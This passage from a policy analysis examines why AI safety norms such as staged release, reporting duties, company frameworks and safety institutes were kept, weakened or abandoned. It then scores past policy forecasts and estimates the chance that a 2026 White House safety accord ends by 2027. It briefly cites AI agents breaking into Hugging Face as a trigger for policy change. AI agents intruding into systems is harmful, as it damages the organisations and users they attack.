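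The reporting duty fits this research closely. The institutes fit it in part. The Trump administration renamed the American institute within five months of taking office, and Britain's Labour government renamed the one it had inherited from the Conservatives within eight. The NeurIPS requirement also lasted only until new organisers took over, so new people seem to bring changes even when no political party is involved.

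Turnover explains the companies' retreat less well. Anthropic first loosened its framework in October 2024, before the presidential election and under the same leaders who had written it. Partisanship didn't end government testing for good either, since Trump himself brought it back in 2026. A norm's ties to one party predict what happens to it only if a government controls it, and only soon after power changes hands.

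### Whether outsiders can check compliance

Norms that were easy to check did not last longer in these cases, even though companies risk embarrassment if outsiders can see them break a norm. Anyone could read the NeurIPS statements, but the organisers weakened the requirement after one year. Anyone could also see whether a developer had published a model in stages. Outsiders could not check the reports that companies sent to the Commerce Department, yet that norm lasted just as long as the other two.

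*Norm challenges and norm death* (Panke and Petersohn, 2016) uses six case studies of international norms to examine why strong challenges abolish some norms but only limit others. It finds that a challenge succeeds only if the challengers are stronger than the defenders, and that the outcome then depends on how precise the norm is and how stable its environment is. A vague norm in a stable environment survives with a narrower scope because people can reinterpret it, while a precise norm in a changing environment is abolished because its wording leaves no room for reinterpretation.

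AI is a changing environment, and the table roughly follows this pattern. The three abandoned norms were fairly precise: publish weaker versions first, stop if the safeguards aren't ready, and report any run above 10²⁶ operations. The three weakened norms left much more room for interpretation. Authors had to discuss their work's effects, companies had to publish a framework, and developers were supposed to let governments test their models.

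Part of this pattern may be an illusion, however, because a company that stops following a vague norm can usually still claim to comply. Companies may have abandoned some of the "weakened" norms in practice.

Percy and Sandholtz (2022), in *Why norms rarely die*, argue that scholars declare norms dead too readily. They re-examined four norms that others had called dead or dying, including those against torture and unrestricted submarine warfare, and concluded that each had become obsolete, changed or been replaced by another norm. They argue that norms belong to larger structures that help them survive even widespread violation, and that a declining norm sometimes reappears in a modified form.

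Staged release partly supports them. It became obsolete when the leading developers stopped releasing weights and so had nothing to release in stages, and restricted access followed in 2026. But when OpenAI released weights again in August 2025, it did not return to staged release. "Abandonment" still seems the right word for that decision, though a later historian might see a single norm of caution that changed form several times.

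### Whether an organisation depends on it

An organisation with staff and a budget has people who want its work to continue, and it keeps skills and contacts that a later government can use. The American institute survived a government that disliked its name, and it was ready when officials decided in 2026 that they wanted new models tested. No comparable body depended on the reporting duty. The Commerce officials responsible for it still had export controls to run after it ended.

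Lewis gives examples from 1995 that resemble these two outcomes. Congress eliminated the Bureau of Mines, along with its staff and most of its functions. It also ended the National Biological Service as an independent agency, but moved most of its people and work to the US Geological Survey. Lewis doesn't count an agency as terminated if only its name changed, so neither renaming of the American institute would count as a termination in his data.

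His figures also give reason not to rely on this protection. In 1995 Congress closed its advisory Office of Technology Assessment after 23 years. James and colleagues found that British agencies were somewhat safer if they depended less on government appropriations. CAISI depends heavily on them, and its small budget would be easy to cut.

An organisation may also outlive its original purpose. The American institute kept testing models but stopped publishing reports on unreleased American ones. Companies' safety teams didn't prevent executives from loosening the frameworks, because the teams work for those executives. Staff and a budget seem to preserve the ability to act on a norm better than they preserve the norm itself, though that ability makes the norm easier to revive.

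### What the opponents dispute

A norm's survival may also depend on what its opponents dispute. *Things We Lost in the Fire* (Deitelhoff and Zimmermann, 2013) distinguishes two kinds of dispute. In a dispute over *application*, people accept a norm but disagree about whether it covers a particular case and what it requires there. Such disputes are normal and may strengthen the norm by clarifying it. In a dispute over *validity*, people question whether anyone should have to follow the norm at all. This tends to weaken the norm over time, because violations spread and people stop condemning them.

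Deitelhoff and Zimmermann illustrate this with two cases. In 2005 the members of the United Nations agreed on a responsibility to protect people from atrocities such as genocide. Governments have argued ever since about where it applies. When France's foreign minister invoked it after a storm devastated Myanmar in 2008, the debate that followed established that it doesn't generally cover natural disasters. Hardly anyone disputed the responsibility itself. The second case is the ban on commercial whaling, which was agreed in 1982 and had stopped it by the end of the decade. But the argument later moved from how to apply the ban to whether it was justified, and observers came to see the ban as close to collapse.

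Zimmermann and Deitelhoff, with three colleagues, later tested their argument on six cases, including torture and the slave trade, in *International Norm Disputes* (2023). Norms stayed robust when challengers disputed only how to apply them, unless the dispute became permanent. In the four modern cases, disputes turned to whether the norm itself was valid because of how fair people thought the international institutions' procedures were. In the two historical cases, the challengers' relative power mattered.

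Several AI cases match this pattern. When JD Vance dismissed "hand-wringing about safety" in Paris, he was attacking the purpose of the AI safety institutes, and the American one dropped "safety" from its name within four months. Critics of the reporting duty argued for more than a year about where to set its threshold, without visibly weakening the duty. In 2026 the industry argued over how long the government should have to review a new model. The industry assumed that some review would take place, and the dispute ended with one.

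The distinction is harder to use for prediction, because people who have already decided to drop a norm will naturally say that it was never justified. An attack on the norm's validity may therefore be a result of the reversal and not a cause. The finding about fairness is more useful because perceived unfairness can be observed before a reversal. If Zimmermann and colleagues are right, companies that find the government's secret testing framework unfair may move from arguing about the length of the review to arguing against reviews altogether.

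### Whether evidence of harm revives a norm

New evidence of danger came before each of the clearest revivals. Trump signed his order on testing 56 days after Anthropic announced what Mythos could do. The call to slow down failed in 2023 but succeeded with company leaders about two months after AI agents broke into Hugging Face. By contrast, OpenAI had found no strong evidence of misuse by the time it released the full GPT-2, and nobody worked hard to keep staged release going.

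Other evidence did not revive any norms. In 2025, American government testers easily defeated a DeepSeek model's safeguards, yet the testing framework adopted the next year leaves out open models. An advance warning system should help to prevent events like the break-in at Hugging Face, but the federal government hasn't restored the duty to report training runs.

Mythos was different because it worried powerful organisations, including the government, and because officials could respond easily through CAISI. Evidence of harm seems to revive a norm when influential people feel at risk and someone can act, though the revived norm is not necessarily the one best suited to the danger.

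The effect can also fade quickly. OpenAI's restraint over releases in autumn 2026 lasted less than ten weeks, although the company had improved its monitoring by the time the restraint ended.

### Whether fast adoption predicts fast reversal

Some research supports the common expectation that a norm that spreads quickly will disappear quickly. *How adoption speed affects the abandonment of cultural tastes* (2009) examines more than 100 years of data on first names in France and the United States. Names that caught on faster also fell out of use faster. Expectant parents hesitated to choose a name that had recently become much more popular, because they thought it would be a fad.

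That mechanism doesn't transfer well to AI. Parents choose a name partly for the impression it gives of them, and a fashionable one loses its appeal, but no laboratory appears to have dropped a safety test because too many others were using it. The table also shows almost exactly zero correlation between months to adoption and months to reversal across the seven reversed norms. The NeurIPS statement took about two years to become a rule and lasted about as long as the reporting duty, which was adopted in three months. Secrecy about training spread in about two months and has lasted longest of all.

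Quick adoption and easy reversal may still go together when they have the same cause. A promise that requires no sacrifice to make is quick to sign and easy to drop. A president can issue an executive order without a vote in Congress, and the next president can revoke it the same way. In both cases, the form of the norm makes it fast to adopt and fast to reverse, so adopting it more slowly would not have made it more durable.

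The choice of examples can create a false pattern too. *The Effect of Selection Bias in Studies of Fads and Fashions* (Denrell and Kovács, 2015) followed 662,868 words that first appeared in The New York Times between 1990 and 2006. Only about 3% reached ten mentions in a year, and two thirds of those later fell to zero. A study of only once-popular words would therefore consist mostly of dramatic rises and falls and miss the great majority that never rose. Denrell and Kovács used simulations and the newspaper data to show that such studies exaggerate how much a recent increase in popularity adds to later popularity. Their results don't settle whether a fast rise causes a fast fall, but they are a good reason to distrust an answer based on famous cases.

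### Why the comparison supports only modest conclusions

The table has the same weakness, because people remember AI norms that rose or fell dramatically. Nobody writes much about the norm of publishing a document on a new model's abilities and safety tests, which companies still follow, though sometimes late. A fuller list would include more quiet practices like this and would probably make AI norms look more durable. It would also include more proposals that never caught on.

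Research on government agencies shows how much the selection of cases can matter. Lewis describes a 1976 study in which Herbert Kaufman found that only 27 of 421 agencies had ended, which helped convince many scholars that agencies are nearly immortal. But Kaufman's sample left out every agency that began after 1923 and closed before 1973. Once Lewis included short-lived agencies, more than half had ended.

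The AI cases also share causes. Four of the seven reversals fell between October 2024 and June 2025, when the United States had an election and a new administration, and competition grew fiercer. Three of those four involved government policy. The four reversals are closer to one or two events than to four independent tests, and a different election result might have changed most of them.

Nine norms are too few to separate six predictors. Six yes-or-no features can combine in 64 ways, so most combinations have no example. The features also tend to occur together. The reporting duty was precise, belonged to one administration and had no organisation of its own, and one signature could end it. Any one of these features might have been enough to cause its reversal. The comparison can rule out simple claims, such as that only laws last or that fast norms always fail, but it can't show how much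 each feature contributes.

Some outcomes are too recent to judge. The Illinois and New York laws haven't taken effect, and the White House accord is ten weeks old. Anyone judging the features now also knows how most of the cases turned out, and may be tempted to describe a failed norm as one that was always fragile. A fairer test would record the features of today's norms now and check two years later which norms had been reversed.

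## Forecasting whether a norm will last

Since 2024, forecasters have put probabilities on several changes in American AI policy, and some of those forecasts can now be scored. The scores look good, partly because many of the questions were easy. Forecasters can also use the nine norms compared in the previous section to estimate a rough yearly rate of reversal and apply it to the White House accord of September 2026.

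### How well forecasters have done

The Brier score of a forecast is

*(p − o)²*,

where *p* is the probability the forecaster gave and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better. A perfect forecast scores 0, a confident mistake scores 1, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

In January 2024 Metaculus, a website that combines many people's forecasts, opened a question on whether a president would revoke or materially amend Biden's Executive Order 14110 before November 2028. The final forecast in Metaculus' *Will the Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development* (2024) was 88.5%. Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, so the forecast's Brier score is (0.885 − 1)² = 0.013.

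That is an excellent score, but the question had become easy. Improve the News' *Will Trump rescind Bidens AI safety order* collects predictions from the weeks after the November election, including one on 8 November of "a day one repeal". Kalshi, where people trade contracts that pay a dollar if an event happens, opened a market the next day, according to Kalshi's *Will Trump take down or change Biden’s AI order* (2024). By then, forecasters no longer had to predict the election, which was the hard part. In January 2024, a forecaster who thought the election was a toss-up and was sure that only Trump would repeal the order would have said 50% and scored 0.25, despite understanding the policy perfectly.

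California's SB 1047 was a better test. On 20 September 2024, nine days before Governor Newsom vetoed the bill, traders on Manifold, a play-money prediction market, gave a veto a 77% chance (*Which action will Governor Newsom take regarding SB 1047?*, 2024). The odds had been about even when someone asked, in the online discussion *Why do people think there’s a ~50% chance that Newsom will veto*, why they were so high when only about 15% of bills get vetoed. Two people replied with estimates of 80% and 60%, pointing out that Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, had taken the unusual step of denouncing a state bill, and that Newsom had national ambitions. A forecast based only on the 15% base rate would have had a Brier score of 0.72, on a scale where 0 is best and 1 is worst.

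Scores for forecasts of the 2026 order on testing depend heavily on luck and wording. Octagon AI (2026), which analyses prediction markets, recorded Kalshi's prices on 9 May. Traders put the chance of a presidential order for federal review of AI models at 18% before 1 June and 38% before 1 July. Trump signed the order on 2 June, so the 18% forecast scored well. But he had been about three hours from signing on 21 May. If he had signed then, and Kalshi had counted the order as a review process, the same forecast would have scored a poor 0.67.

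It is debatable whether the order created a review process. *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order Reveals Accelerationists Still Rule*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes model sharing under the order as "purely voluntary" and largely an expansion of what companies already did. Traders on another market, Polymarket, may have had the same doubt. Around the time of the signing, *Trump orders federal review of AI model releases by...?* (2026) showed only a 27% chance of a qualifying action by 30 June.

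Two panels also made forecasts that can now be scored. In the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will the U.S. federal government enact legislation that substantively regulates*, the crowd's last forecast was a 1% chance of a binding federal AI law before 2026. X-Risk Daily reported that in May 2026 the forecasting group Sentinel gave a 32% chance that the government would regulate all new frontier models by 3 November.

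| Forecaster | Event | Probability | Did it happen? | Brier score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Metaculus | Order 14110 revoked or amended | 88.5% | Yes | 0.013 |
| Manifold | Newsom vetoes SB 1047 | 77% | Yes | 0.053 |
| Base rate for vetoes | Newsom vetoes SB 1047 | 15% | Yes | 0.72 |
| Kalshi | Review order before 1 June 2026 | 18% | No | 0.032 |
| Kalshi | Review order before 1 July 2026 | 38% | Depends on the definition | 0.38 or 0.14 |
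| RAND's panel | Binding federal AI law before 2026 | 1% | No | 0.0001 |
| Sentinel | All frontier releases regulated by 3 November 2026 | 32% | No, the review is voluntary | 0.10 |

Forecasts about federal preemption of state AI laws are less informative than they seem. Good Judgment Open's *Before 1 January 2026, will the US Senate pass "reconciliation" legislation* (2025) shows a 3% chance that the Senate's budget bill would include a moratorium on state laws, and Metaculus' *Will the One Big Beautiful Bill Act contain a 5+ year AI* (2025) shows 0.1%, but both figures date from after the Senate voted the moratorium down. In Manifold's *Federal AI preemption provision passes by July 14, 2025?* (2025), one trader correctly predicted that the moratorium would fail, but argued that it would fail because it broke the Senate's budget rules. Hendrix (2025) reports in *US Senate Drops Proposed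 Moratorium on State AI Laws in Budget Vote* that it failed after a compromise between two Republican senators collapsed.

A longer-running question, Manifold's *Federal AI preemption passes by January 3, 2027?* (2025), is still open. Traders gave such a law a 38% chance of passing by that date in November 2025 and a 24% chance in March 2026, when the market had 13 traders. If Congress passes no such law in the next four weeks, those forecasts will have Brier scores of 0.14 and 0.058.

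Half a dozen scores are too few to show whether forecasters are well calibrated, meaning that the events they call 70% likely happen about 70% of the time. All the scored questions concern American governments, and none is about whether a company will keep a promise. On several of them, a forecaster who knew nothing about AI could score well by predicting that Congress would do nothing, which is usually right.

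### Defining the outcome

A forecast about the accord needs an outcome that two people who disagree about AI would judge the same way. Manifold's *10 year moratorium on any regulation on AI through Budget reconciliation bill?* (2025) lacked one. When senators turned the proposed ban on state AI laws into a condition for federal money, the market's creator had to decide how large a penalty would count as a ban. He ruled that $500 million per state was too little and that $40 billion might be enough, and later closed the market while he worked out how to settle it.

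For the accord, the question is which of these comes first, up to 31 December 2027:

- *Written into law.* A federal statute requires frontier developers to have an independent outsider assess their safety controls. Executive orders and state laws don't count.
- *Formally dropped.* The White House publicly withdraws the accord, or at least three of the six companies say publicly that they no longer follow it.

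If neither happens by then, the accord counts as still standing, even if every company quietly ignores it.

### From past reversals to a probability

The simplest estimate of a reversal rate divides the number of reversals by the total time observed. One norm watched for one year is a norm-year. Three reversals in ten norm-years give a rate of 0.3 a year. If the rate is constant, the chance that a norm lasts *t* years is

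*S(t) = exp(−rate × t)*.

If a norm's reversal rate is 0.3 a year, its chance of lasting two years is exp(−0.3 × 2), or about 55%. The formula comes from dividing the period into many short intervals, each with the same small risk of reversal, and multiplying the chances of surviving each one. The chance of reversal in the first year is 26%, slightly less than 30%, because a norm that has already been reversed can't be reversed again.

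The comparative table contains seven reversals. The norms lasted a total of 126 months, or 10.5 norm-years, counting each one until its first reversal, or until 5 December 2026 if it had none. The rate is therefore 7 ÷ 10.5 = 0.67 reversals per norm-year. From 5 December 2026 to the end of 2027 is 1.07 years, so a norm's chance of some reversal in that time is 1 − exp(−0.67 × 1.07), or 51%.

But "formally dropped" is closest to abandonment, and only three of the seven norms were abandoned: staged release, the promise to pause and the reporting duty. Norms that were only weakened or renamed could still have been abandoned later, so I also count the months after those changes. This adds 66 months for company frameworks, safety institutes and government testing. The NeurIPS statement adds none, because the norm became hard to track once it was a checklist item. The total is three abandonments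 in 16 norm-years, a rate of 0.19 per year, which gives an 18% chance of abandonment by the end of 2027.

Three is a very small count, so even if the cases were independent, the standard 90% interval for the rate would run from 5% to 40%.

### Adjusting for this accord

The accord's features mostly make a formal end less likely than 18%. Trump could withdraw it without asking anyone, but he would be repudiating an agreement he signed and praised. A new president ended the reporting duty, whereas Trump's term lasts until January 2029, so no successor will inherit the accord before the deadline. The accord also requires little of the companies, and a company can stop following it without an announcement. Anthropic had to openly withdraw its promise to pause because the promise was specific enough for people to notice a breach. A reasonable estimate for a formal end is 7%, with a range of 3%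 to 18%.

The table can't be used to estimate the chance of a law because it records how norms ended, not how they became statutes, but other forecasts help a little. In mid-2025, the Metaculus page with the moratorium question also listed a 35% chance that a federal law, regulation or order would mandate safety checks for AI models before 20 January 2029. Spreading that probability evenly over time gives about 12% for the period to the end of 2027. The figure for this question should be lower, since a statute is harder to get than an order.

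Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, reported that the accord itself includes the line "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations". In June, Hashim, in *The best AI bill yet may not get far*, expected the main federal AI bill to stall, partly because House Democrats didn't want to give Republicans a win before the midterm elections. That reason no longer applies, and Democrats are due to control both houses from January. But most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and this one would also need Trump's signature or a veto override. A fair estimate is 6%, with a range of 2% to 15%.

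Only the first of the two outcomes to happen counts, so their probabilities can be added. They total 13%, with a range of roughly 5% to 30%. The accord will therefore most likely still be in place as a voluntary document at the end of 2027.

### How much the answer depends on the assumptions

The definition of reversal matters more than any adjustment above. If Trump replaced the accord with a document that had a new title but the same four layers of control, the accord would still stand under the definition used here, while a broader definition would count the renaming as a reversal. The next table shows the unadjusted chance of reversal by the end of 2027 under different definitions.

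| What counts as reversal | Reversals | Norm-years | Yearly rate | Chance by end of 2027 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Abandonment only | 3 | 16.0 | 0.19 | 18% |
| Abandonment only, leaving out the promise to pause | 2 | 14.3 | 0.14 | 14% |
| Abandonment only, leaving out secrecy about training | 3 | 12.4 | 0.24 | 23% |
| Abandonment or weakening | 6 | 12.3 | 0.49 | 41% |
| Abandonment, weakening or renaming | 7 | 10.5 | 0.67 | 51% |
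| All three kinds, leaving out secrecy about training | 7 | 6.9 | 1.01 | 66% |

Secrecy about training has so much influence because it accounts for a third of the observed time in the broadest count. It is also the norm least like the accord, since it serves the companies commercially. There is a good case for leaving it out, and doing so would make the accord look more fragile.

A constant rate is the least realistic assumption. Four of the seven reversals fell in the nine months from October 2024 to June 2025. The norms then at risk add up to about 2.9 norm-years, so the rate was about 1.4 a year during those months and 0.4 the rest of the time. The contrast is somewhat exaggerated, because the window was drawn around the reversals after they had happened. With a changing rate, the formula uses the rates added up over time:

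*S = exp(−(rate₁ × time₁ + rate₂ × time₂ + …))*.

The chance of any kind of reversal falls from 51% to 34% if all of 2027 is quiet. It is 49% if three months are turbulent, and 77% if the whole period resembles that winter and spring. Scaling the abandonment rate in the same way gives an 11% chance of abandonment in a quiet year and a 34% chance in a turbulent one.

The next presidential election is in November 2028, which suggests a fairly quiet year for the accord. But a new model can change federal policy without a change of president, as Mythos did within two months. A forecast to the end of 2029 would also have to account for a new administration, and extending 2027's rate would probably make the accord look too safe.

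### Dates to watch in 2027

| Date | Event | How it should change the forecast |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 January 2027 | The New York and Illinois laws take effect | If companies complain of conflicting duties, a federal law becomes somewhat more likely |
| January 2027 | The new Congress meets | A bill on outside audits with Republican sponsors in the Senate could double the chance of a law |
| January 2027 | Anthropic is due to start the training it postponed | A longer delay would suggest that caution can survive competition, though the accord doesn't require it |
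| 29 September 2027 | The accord's first anniversary | If no company has said who audits it, the accord is probably lapsing in practice |
| 1 January 2028 | Illinois starts to require yearly audits | Companies that hire auditors during 2027 will find the accord's audits cheap to keep |

Some of the most important events have no scheduled date. For example, the federal task force set up to challenge state AI laws could sue. State of AI's *Federal vs state AI regulation* lists transparency laws for frontier models, such as California's, among the most likely early targets. If a court struck one down, the companies would lose a legal reason to keep following much of the accord, but Congress would face more pressure to act.

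Trump also told reporters in September that he would name someone to oversee the accord, and suggested a committee of about ten people to "watch over the whole enterprise", according to Rugaber and colleagues. An overseer who regularly asked companies for reports would give the accord an organisation that depended on it. Having an organisation of this kind helped government testing return in 2026. Such an overseer should cut the chance of a formal end to the accord by perhaps half.

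Another incident like the break-in at Hugging Face would probably matter more than anything in the table. It could raise the chance of a law to 15% or 20%, particularly if it harmed voters or businesses that lobby. It could also lead the White House to replace the accord with something stricter. The definitions above would count that as dropping the accord, so a forecaster should record why the accord ended as well as whether it did.

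### A surviving text and actual compliance

Forecasts of this kind concern documents. The chance that companies do what a document requires is

*P(comply) = P(survives) × P(comply if it survives) + P(ends) × P(comply if it ends)*.

Suppose a law has a 90% chance of lasting through 2027, and companies are 60% likely to follow it if it lasts and 30% likely to keep doing what it required if it doesn't. The chance of compliance is then 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.3, or 57%. Making the law certain to last would raise that to only 60%, while making companies 90% likely to follow it if it lasts would raise it to 84%.

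Whether a norm's text survives and whether people comply with it also depend on different causes. A text tends to survive because repeal takes time and somebody has to want it. Compliance depends on how burdensome the rule is, whether anyone checks, and whether the people in charge intend to enforce it. A forecaster who correctly predicted that the text of the unenforced AI Diffusion Rule would survive would have learned almost nothing about chip exports. Correctly predicting that Anthropic would drop its promise to pause would likewise not have indicated that the company would later delay training.

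For the accord, forecasters could separately ask whether at least four of the six companies will have publicly named an outside auditor and confirmed a completed assessment by 31 December 2027. That is less likely than not, although the accord itself will very probably still exist. Even this question would measure only the compliance that companies disclose.
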